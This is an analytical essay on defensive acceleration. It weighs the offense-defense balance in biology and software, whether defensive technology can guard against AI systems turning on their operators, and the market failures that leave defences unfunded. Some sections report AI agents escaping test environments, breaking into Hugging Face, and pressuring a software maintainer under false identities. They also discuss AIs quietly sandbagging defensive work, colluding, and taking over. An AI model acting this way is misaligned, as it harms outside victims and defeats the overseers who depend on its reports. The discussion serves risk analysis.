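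Better technology is less likely to favor defenders in biology than in software. If someone publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, nobody can send everyone an updated immune system. A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to a software update, but somebody has to design, test and manufacture it, then get it to people one at a time. That can take months or years even when it works, and many viruses still have no cure.

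A contagious virus spreads by itself once someone releases it, whereas a thief exploiting a software flaw usually has to act, or program a computer to act, against each machine he robs. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin imagines a "super plague" that kills 45% of its victims and in which each case infects 18 other people. One case would then lead to more than 100,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection. Because each round is 18 times larger than the last, a defence that would have worked in the first week may be hopeless if nobody notices the outbreak until the fourth.

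By the same arithmetic, defence could still work, because an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If clean air, masks, fast tests and similar measures each halved the spread independently, five of them would cut Buterin's plague from 18 new infections per case to about 0.6. Four would leave it just above one, so the outbreak would keep growing. For a disease in which each case infects three others, two measures would be enough. This is only an illustration, since real measures overlap and people tire of them. But it suggests that biological defence, too, may do little until there is enough of it, and then become very effective.

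Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions still help show what a defender should try to cover. Nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design, but diseases reach people by far fewer routes, and an air filter can remove a virus that nobody has identified. The *International AI Safety Report* includes measures such as cutting indoor transmission and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Buterin adds early warning, for instance by testing sewage for unusual pathogens and looking for clusters of people on social media who report feeling ill. He thinks people watching public data might have detected Covid as much as a month earlier.

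Biology and software differ in degree. Some malicious programs also copy themselves from machine to machine, and a control system that can never be switched off is almost as hard to patch as a human body. Biology is worse for defenders because it combines rapid spread, slow countermeasures and no quick repair.

### How strong is the evidence that some fields favour attack?

The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. AI helps both sides find flaws, and the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to AI models, what research receives funding, and what standards apply when organisations use AI tools. The report identifies one handicap for defenders. Criminals can use a tool that fails half the time, but a company that runs essential services wants to know that a tool is reliable before trusting it, and there is no standard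 way to check.

According to the same report, attackers may currently have the advantage in biology, and AI may increase it. The evidence for this is thin, since the report cites only one study, which Aveggio and colleagues published through the research organisation RAND in 2025.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more confident in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, because pathogens self-replicate and cures are slow to develop. They argue the same for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where software stays unpatched for years, though they accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser can hold up better. They also cite Reagan's missile shield project, which failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy spending.

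These are sensible reasons, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure what either side gets for its money. The lack of a cure for a virus matters less if clean air prevents most people from catching it. The comparison between Chrome and a power grid suggests that the balance in cyber defence depends heavily on how people maintain their systems. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, a field that favours attack at today's level of investment may favour defence at a higher one.

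*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attacking. And whichever side has the advantage, the goal is to shift the balance towards defence. That is a fair point for someone choosing which defences to fund, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI capability to the public needs to know who would gain more from it. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to spread dual-use technology widely when it favours defence, and to restrict it when it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Applying this rule requires at least a rough judgement about the balance.

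### Preparing defences before a capability spreads

The companies that spend the most on AI usually reach a new capability first, and others get it later, when it is cheaper to build. That gap can give defenders the head start that Bernardi and colleagues describe, if the leading developers use the capability for defence or give defenders early access. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some developers already limit certain cybersecurity and biology products to organisations they have vetted.

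A head start can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, a new tool might find 90% of them while the old one finds 10%. If owners install every repair, the attacker has one usable flaw when the defender gets the new tool first, 81 when the attacker gets it first, and 9 when both have it. A defender with a head start can skip the dangerous middle of the curve, where moderately good tools on both sides leave 25 usable flaws. But if 30% of repairs go uninstalled, the defender's head start leaves about 4 usable flaws, and the number rises to 33 when the attacker catches up, so the defender gains time but little lasting protection.

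Defenders may have little time to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the best closed ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. Attackers could also steal a closed model's weights, and AI data centres may not be able to keep out the most capable of them. Defenders can fix a browser's security flaws within a year, but renovating the ventilation in a country's schools takes longer.

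Developers also have to notice what their models can do. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer may miss a dangerous capability before release. The plan also assumes that the most advanced AI does what its developers want.

In some fields, defenders get hardly any head start because anyone can download the tools. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of AI tools for biology by Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. More than 60% of those were fully open source.

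Even a clear lead may not be enough where attack is much easier than defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that predicts how proteins behave. An attacker could use such a model to develop a toxic agent, and defenders might not easily find a cure even with a very capable model that is somewhat better than the attacker's. The paper also considers what happens when AI in some field gets about as good as it can get. The leaders then have little or no performance advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. Perfect tools would help defenders of the program with 100 flaws if owners installed every repair, because there would be nothing left to exploit, but they would help attackers in a field where it is easier to make a poison than an antidote.

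### When there may be no affordable defence

A day after publishing his notes, Nielsen added his main objection to Buterin's programme, which concerns the worst possible case. He asks people to imagine "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. He uses Bostrom's term "vulnerable world" for a world where such recipes exist.

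Nielsen agrees that people have often responded well to dangerous technologies, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Worse threats tend to produce stronger responses, and he thinks Buterin's programme would strengthen this process. He finds the programme very sensible if no recipes for ruin exist. If they do, he thinks it is a good start but doesn't address how to avoid discovering them, and ignorance is probably the only sensible protection he sees against them.

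A defence that stops most attacks could still fail if a single success is catastrophic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recipe made from household materials could destroy civilization, and that one person in ten million would use it. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 attempts, and a defence that stops 99% of them lets eight through. The defence therefore has to be close to perfect everywhere, while the attacker spends almost nothing. The 9 flaws left in the software example are tolerable only because people can survive most break-ins and repair the damage.

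Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin in Nielsen's sense exists, and looking for one could produce it. The closest example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that could evade immune defences. They would be too hard to make to meet Nielsen's definition. Even so, leading researchers called for a halt to their development, which is closer to Nielsen's answer than to Buterin's. The possibility of such a recipe is a reason to keep some restrictions on dangerous knowledge, as Bostrom's original strategy did. Defence is still worth pursuing, because a threat that looks unstoppable today may have a cheap countermeasure that nobody has thought of.

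In the interview, Buterin replied to a broader version of this worry by arguing that a field that favours attack isn't a disaster in itself, because fields that favour defence can compensate for it. Cannons made castles useless, but he didn't think it was clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more now than it did a thousand years ago.

A commenter on the interview objected that strong cyber defence doesn't seem to make up for weak biological defence, and that physical warfare today hugely favours attack if nuclear weapons are included. The point about nuclear weapons is hard to answer. No shield could stop a large nuclear attack, so countries have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to prevent nuclear attacks.

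The disagreement about cyber and biological defence depends on how an attack works. If an attacker must succeed in several fields, a strong defence in any one of them can stop the whole attack. For example, a terrorist who needs a closed AI model to design a virus may have to steal its weights first, so good computer security would also protect people from disease. He may also have to order DNA from a company that checks its customers' orders. But if he can choose between fields, he will choose the one with the weakest defence, and better security in the others won't help. Protecting the closed model's weights also won't help if he can legally download another suitable model.

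Buterin's reply is more convincing about ordinary losses than about catastrophes. Less computer crime could offset some of the harm from an extra flu outbreak, but no improvement in one field could offset the end of civilization caused by another. And a recipe for ruin, by definition, wouldn't require stealing a model or placing a suspicious order, so there would be few chances to stop someone before they used it.

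## Does defensive technology help against AI systems that act against their operators?

Buterin admitted in 2023 that his defences did not deal directly with a superintelligent AI that turns against people, but by 2025 he thought they could help a good deal against one. An AI is a program in a data centre, so however clever it is, it needs some way to reach people. In *d/acc*, he wrote that an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defence would each block one of these routes.

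In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI that its developer and the US government trust gains control of the world, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same story can cure cancer by 2029.

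He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, only just enough to stop the growth of the plague he imagined in his earlier interview, in which each case infected 18 others. The estimate assumes that most people and buildings have these protections.

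Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail is enough, even if people might not win such a war cleanly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would then have good reason not to try. This requires much less of defensive technology than stopping every attack would. But it assumes that the AI has something to lose, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might accept poor odds.

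The argument that defensive technology helps against AI systems that act against their operators has three premises: the routes by which such systems could do harm are few enough to guard, the defences are ready in time, and the defenders can trust the AI they use.

### Are the routes few enough to guard?

Buterin's list has gaps, some of which he admits. His biological defences don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden and complete victory. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, posted the essay on LessWrong with his own objections, and other people in AI safety added theirs. Abram Demski objected to going through the weapons one at a time, because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. This objection is hard to weigh because no list of defences could answer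 it. It is strongest for an AI far beyond human ability, and weaker for one about as capable as a good team of human hackers, since people then have a fair idea of what to guard.

An AI may also gain power without attacking anyone. In the scenario, people hand it influence because it seems useful and loyal. A system that already runs the factories, advises ministers and controls the army's drones doesn't need to hack anything. Buterin's answer is a political condition rather than a technology. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control would have to run physical security, including disease control and defence against drones. He says this may or may not happen, depending on choices governments make over the next few years.

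Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that defence is enough only if it works in every relevant field, so that it can block every weapon of mass destruction. They call this "a very strong requirement" and don't expect anyone to meet it, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. Threats of retaliation can't make up for gaps in defence if powerful AI spreads to people who don't fear retaliation, such as suicide terrorists.

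Defence must hold in every field where a successful attack would be catastrophic, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such fields and defence has a 90% chance of holding in each. If those chances are independent, the chance that it holds in all five is only 59%.

The requirement is right for a weapon that could carry out the whole attack by itself, but too strong for a plan with several steps, where one good defence can be enough to stop it. An AI that intends to survive its own attack has more to do than a terrorist. It may have to copy itself out of its data centre, get money and recruit helpers, and it needs somebody or something to keep the power stations running after the people who run them are dead. These extra steps offer less protection in *AI 2027*, where the AI already has robots and factories by the time it attacks. Barnett and Scher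 themselves accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks in practice.

### Will the defences be ready in time?

Buterin says his argument is stronger the later powerful AI arrives, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival leaves more room for defence. They disagree about what happens if it arrives soon.

Buterin answers the short-timelines objection by arguing that fast AI would speed up defence too. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he says, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. He also argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI working at enormous speed can't write code without dangerous flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

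Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Scher work, doubted that people build defences early, even when they can. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. One example doesn't prove much, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that people will build a defence just because they can.

Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that an AI takeover would need years of physical building, so a six-month delay seemed fine.

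How much a lead matters depends partly on how AI improves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin pointed out that steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant, whereas faster growth increases it. For example, if AI capability doubles every six months, a developer six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same delay leaves the developer with an eighth of the leader's capability. Buterin considers the worst case to be a sudden leap that only the leader has made.

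Forecasts made in 2026 are consistent with both short and long timelines. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

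If powerful AI is three to five years away, defenders could have better-maintained software, faster detection of intruders and cleaner air in some hospitals and offices, but they could hardly clean the air in most of the world's buildings. Protection would then depend mostly on restricting AI. Over twenty or thirty years, owners will replace much of the world's ventilation anyway, and companies could rewrite their most critical software. But more time doesn't by itself keep one developer from getting far ahead of everyone else, and Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic when that happens.

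### Buying time with a hardware pause

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposed liability rules and an emergency cut in computing power, which are both ways to gain time. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

To enforce the cut, a trusted component in every industrial AI chip would check for weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt one company or one army. Consumer devices would be exempt. The switch would put little burden on developers until somebody used it, and Buterin thinks people could achieve as much in a year of treating the danger like a war as in a hundred years of complacency.

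The pause faces several difficulties. Chips that companies have already installed don't contain the component. Buterin expects people close to the military, whom he regards as the main source of risk, to push hard for exemptions from any treaty on AI hardware. The three bodies would also have to recognise the emergency while they could still act, and resist an AI that tried to forge their signatures or talk them into signing. The pause therefore needs good cyber and information defence.

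He calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he thinks a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

Barnett and Scher want something similar, an "off switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. But they would follow it with a halt that could last decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed safely. Buterin wants the time mainly to build defences, while Barnett and Scher want it to learn how to make AI safe. A year or two might be enough to install many software repairs and air filters, but it would do little for a research problem that takes decades.

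### Can the defenders trust their own AI?

Buterin wants to protect people from a very persuasive AI by giving each of them a slightly weaker AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. He suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers matters most at first, because they make the decisions. Kokotajlo replies that in the bad ending of *AI 2027*, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might manage it later, but too late to matter.

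Demski added that in this scenario the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AI systems would all be on the same side. If a defence would hinder a takeover, they could fail to produce it, or produce a poor version. Hundreds of competing AI companies might not help much, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought several disloyal superintelligences might well cooperate against humanity and divide what they won.

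Davidson suggested that a company could check whether its AI was holding back on defensive work by asking it for the fifty most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own fifty. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could work visibly on many defences and neglect only those that would stop it. A few employees might become suspicious, he said, but they wouldn't be able to convince their colleagues. Finnveden thought the check would have a substantial effect if the whole company took it seriously, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would go to so much trouble.

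This is the weakest of the three premises, though it matters less for some defences than for others. An engineer can test an air filter with smoke, whoever designed it. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that software does what it should, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that a superintelligence would find mistakes in the checking program, or in people's understanding of what the proof showed. That may be true of elaborate software, but it doesn't seem to apply to a filter. There is no comparable test for an AI adviser that is supposed to tell a minister when another AI is lying, so information defence depends on alignment far more than clean air does.

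### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were pursuing a test task and weren't trying to do damage. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they spread through several internal systems over a weekend and obtained some internal datasets and credentials for its services. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean.

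The defences at Hugging Face's entry points failed, but several of its other defences worked. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

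OpenAI's controls did much worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this behaviour had emerged more than two months before the Hugging Face breach. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

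The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a smaller case in its own laboratory on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

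In both cases, the people running the AI noticed late, and ordinary precautions elsewhere limited the harm. This supports Buterin's preference for protecting possible victims over relying on whoever controls the AI. The incidents also give reasons both to trust AI systems and to distrust them. Hugging Face needed only hours to investigate more than 17,000 recorded events with an AI model from another developer, which it ran on its own machines after commercial models had refused the work. That model was close to the independent analyst Buterin has in mind. But one of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents used accounts it left behind. Demski and Finnveden worry about a far more dangerous form of this cooperation.

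Two incidents can't show how often such defences succeed. Nor is 10 runs out of 122 a general failure rate, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had set up some tasks wrongly. It can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Fortune (2026) reported that the outside review of OpenAI's agents by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July. Undetected attacks don't appear in reports, so known incidents make defences look better than they are.

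The agents were also trying to finish a task rather than carrying out a long-term plan to take power. Neither case tested biological defence. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on alert people, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Defence alongside alignment and restrictions

Defensive technology is clearly useful against AI failures that fall short of catastrophe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects such failures to become a regular part of life. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. Jackson thinks a single AI accident could cost anywhere from millions to billions of dollars. Helping hospitals and power companies recover quickly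 from these accidents is worthwhile even to people who don't believe in an AI takeover.

Kokotajlo compares AI systems turning against their operators to murder. Society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it can't give everyone body armour that always works. Likewise, he thinks people may be able to live with some disloyal AI systems, but the most powerful ones have to be trustworthy. Buterin would put more of the effort into defensive technology, but he says alignment research and slowing down superintelligent AI are still good.

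When other people and machines can still keep up with an AI system, defence complements alignment and restrictions by limiting the damage when they fail. Against an AI far ahead of everyone else, defence probably only delays the outcome, and the delay helps little unless someone uses it to solve alignment or stop the AI. In the cases Buterin and his critics describe, defence doesn't replace alignment or restrictions. As Davidson points out, Buterin's argument also gives a reason to avoid merging all AI development into one project. If there are several developers and only one learns to build a trustworthy AI, that AI can help defend people against the others, but if a single project gets it wrong, there is no other AI to help.

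## Why might a useful defence fail to make money?

Buterin wants developers to build defences such as air filters and tools that find flaws, partly for profit. Nielsen objected that Buterin's 2023 essay doesn't explain where the profit would come from. Safety and security are partly public goods, and markets have supplied too little of them in the past. Nielsen thought Buterin was relying mostly on developers' values to make up the shortfall. He wanted to know how the market would have to change to make safety relatively more profitable, and compared this to putting a price on carbon.

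### A simple model

Suppose a defence would reduce expected harm by L, the size of the harm multiplied by how much the defence lowers its probability. If developing and supplying the defence costs C, it is worth building when L is greater than C. But the company that builds it usually collects much less than L, because the defence also protects people who don't buy it, and because customers won't pay as much as it is worth to them.

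The buyer's share of the loss, b, is the fraction of the prevented harm that would have fallen on the paying customer. The seller's share of the benefit, s, is the fraction of the customer's benefit that the seller can collect as revenue. The seller's revenue is therefore s × b × L, and the defence is profitable only if that exceeds C.

In an invented example, a defence prevents $100 million in losses (L) and costs the company $20 million (C). Its customers would have borne 20% of those losses (b), and they pay the company 25% of what they save (s). They therefore save $20 million and pay $5 million. The company loses $15 million, its customers gain $15 million, and everyone else gains $80 million without paying anything. Society gains $80 million overall, but a company that expects these figures won't build the defence. If customers bore 80% of the losses instead, the company would break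 even.

| Buyer's share of the loss (b) | Seller's share of the benefit (s) | Revenue | Company's profit | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | $5 million | −$15 million | $80 million |
| 80% | 25% | $20 million | 0 | $80 million |
| 20% | 100% | $20 million | 0 | $80 million |
| 80% | 50% | $40 million | $20 million | $80 million |

The company makes a profit only if s × b is greater than C divided by L, which is 20% in this example. A cheaper defence can be profitable with much smaller shares. If C were $4 million, the company would make a profit of $1 million even with the figures in the first row. So the market may still supply a defence when the company selling it captures only a small part of the benefit.

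The model leaves out the product's other benefits, such as the electricity from a solar panel. These can make the product profitable regardless of b. The model also assumes that breaking even is enough, although investors will want at least what they could earn elsewhere, for instance from general-purpose AI. For rare disasters, the value of L is also largely a guess.

### Losses that fall on somebody else

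Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical weakness does. His best evidence was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

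The result is what the model would predict, though a comparison of four countries can't rule out other explanations. The American rule put the loss on the bank, which was also best able to prevent it. In the other countries, b was close to zero for the bank until the fraud became severe.

Software companies, like the European banks, often bear little of the loss when their security fails. Laiba Khalid's *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* describes how attackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021 to break into more than 30,000 American organisations. It cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for the clients' losses, while Microsoft mainly suffered damage to its reputation and the cost of fixing the flaws. American courts and regulators usually pursue the company that was attacked, according to Emma Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS.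 There is no clear precedent for making the software supplier pay, and SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its product.

For a software company, C also includes lost time and lost support from outside programmers, on top of the wages of its security engineers. Anderson points out that the first company to reach a market often ends up dominating it, so it can be rational to ship a flawed product early and fix it later. Security features can also make work harder for the programmers whose applications attract users to a platform.

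Changing the law can move losses back to the company that could prevent them, but only up to what that company can pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and b is 0.1%. It would refuse to pay $2 million for a defence that removed the danger completely, even though the defence would be worth $1 billion to society as a whole. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It limits what Buterin's liability rules could do about the worst outcomes, such as the end of civilization, after which nobody could enforce them.

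### When protection depends on the neighbours

If many people benefit from the same defence, each may wait for someone else to pay for it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the example of a wall around a city. If the wall's strength depends on the total amount of work people put in, the citizen who gains the most for his effort does all the work. He stops once another dollar of work would bring him less than a dollar of safety, although it would bring the city much more. In Varian's version with identical citizens, the total amount of work is the same however many citizens there are. In a city of 100 people, the last dollar of work brings each of them a dollar of safety, or $100 in total, so the city would gain from more work.

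The same thing happens if there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Outbreak warnings are a bit like this, and each country would prefer another to provide them.

The result is different if each citizen maintains one stretch of the wall and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. Nobody can then rely on a neighbour's hard work. Varian shows that identical citizens, however many there are, can build the wall to the height that is best for the city. But they can also get stuck at a lower height, because raising one stretch alone is pointless. If the citizens differ, the one with the least to gain for his effort determines the height for everyone. A security company that sells to the careful hospitals in a network may therefore do little to protect them, because intruders come in through the one that refused to buy.

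Kunreuther and Heal studied a similar problem in *Interdependent Security* (2002), using the example of two airlines that transfer bags to each other. Each can screen its own passengers' bags but has no time to screen those transferred from the other airline. In 1988, a bomb in a bag checked in at Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport had inspected the bag.

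In their example, losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. These probabilities are unrealistically high, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each airline's expected cost depends on whether the other screens.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
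|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening leaves an airline 15 better off if the other airline also screens, but 5 worse off if it doesn't, because some of the planes saved from one bomb would have been destroyed by a transferred bag anyway. So there are two stable outcomes: either both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither screens and each expects to lose 280. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended this analysis to other risks of an event that can happen only once.

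At a price of 185, a company that sells screening machines may win both airlines as customers or neither. If it could cut the price to 179, each airline would buy regardless of what it expected the other to do. But if the chance of receiving a bomb from the other airline were 50% instead of 10%, the price would have to fall below 100 to have the same effect.

Kunreuther and Heal think the problem can be even worse in computer networks, because an intruder who reaches one machine can often compromise the rest easily. The incentive to protect any one machine then approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. A computer's owner also has little reason to care about the danger it poses to strangers. Anderson credits Varian with observing that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using their computers against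 Amazon or Microsoft.

A person has least reason to get vaccinated when everyone else already has, because there is nobody left to catch the disease from. A vaccine seller's success can therefore reduce demand among the remaining customers. Network security has the opposite problem. Customers have least reason to buy it when nobody else has, so a seller may struggle to get started.

### How much a company should spend on its own losses

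Even if every loss fell on the company that could prevent it, the company shouldn't spend as much on security as it expects to lose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much it should spend. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without any extra security, and let K be the company's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The expected loss is then v × K. If the company spends z on extra security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The company's net gain is

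[v − S(z, v)] × K − z.

Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so a company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

In one example, K is $400,000 and every attack succeeds if the company spends nothing on defence. Spending $100,000 cuts the chance of success to a half, $200,000 to a third, and $300,000 to a quarter.

| Spending on security | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
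|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best choice is to spend $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and accept that half of all attacks will still succeed. A company that spent $300,000 would be no better off than one that spent nothing. If only half of attacks succeeded before any spending, the best choice would be about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss in that case.

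Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of the function S, a company should never spend more on protection than about 37% of its expected loss (the exact limit is 1/e). In one of these families, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the customers in the greatest danger may rationally buy nothing. With K at $400,000 again, spending is worthwhile only if between roughly 10% and 70% of attacks would otherwise succeed.

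*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many other functions. Active Cyber (2026), a trade site, still describes 37% as a widely used benchmark. But the figure depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumption that a company can buy security in small amounts without large fixed costs. A single product that removed the whole danger could be worth almost as much to its buyer as the entire expected loss.

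For defensive technology, the more important restriction is that the model counts only the company's own losses. Suppose a company bears 20% of a $100 million expected harm, as in the first example. If it follows the 37% rule, it will spend at most $7.4 million on the problem, and part of that will go to its own staff. Even if the seller collected all of it, that wouldn't pay for a $20 million defence. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophes and the protection of national assets. They assume that a company cares only about average losses, which is reasonable for a stolen customer list but not for something that could destroy the company.

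### Why sellers collect so little

Customers may refuse to pay for a good defence because they can't tell it from a bad one. Anderson explained this with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

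Security products are even harder to judge than cars. If a company buys software to detect intruders and it finds none, the company can't tell whether the software is useless or nobody has broken in. Anderson adds that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers, because nobody will fire them for it if something goes wrong.

Independent testing should help, but whether it does depends on who pays the testers. Under a certification scheme called the Common Criteria, the seller hires the evaluator and can shop around for the one who will ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in every one. Disputed evaluations are bound to look worse than typical ones, but sellers do have the incentive he describes.

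Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison between security products and used cars, on the grounds that sellers of security products don't know how good the products are either. It cites Forrester research, commissioned by Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, though the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that buyers are ignorant, but little evidence that sellers are. Honest sellers who know which products work can offer guarantees or submit to tests, but if nobody knows, someone first has to find out how to measure whether a product works.

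Sellers who know about a problem may also keep quiet. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had used its Claude models to carry out a cyberattack. It argues that markets punish companies that reveal such misuse, while competitors who say nothing go unpunished. The piece doesn't measure the punishment, but the worry is plausible, and such silence would make it even harder for customers to compare AI products.

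A seller may also face a single powerful customer, such as a health ministry or an army. A government that buys for the whole population should care about nearly all the harm, so b is close to 100%. But it can also push s very low. Suppose that of the $20 million cost in the first example, $18 million is for development and $2 million is for production. Once the company has spent the $18 million, it is better off accepting any offer above $2 million than selling nothing. If the government offers $5 million, the company loses $15 million, just as it did with private customers, so a company that expects this won't start development.

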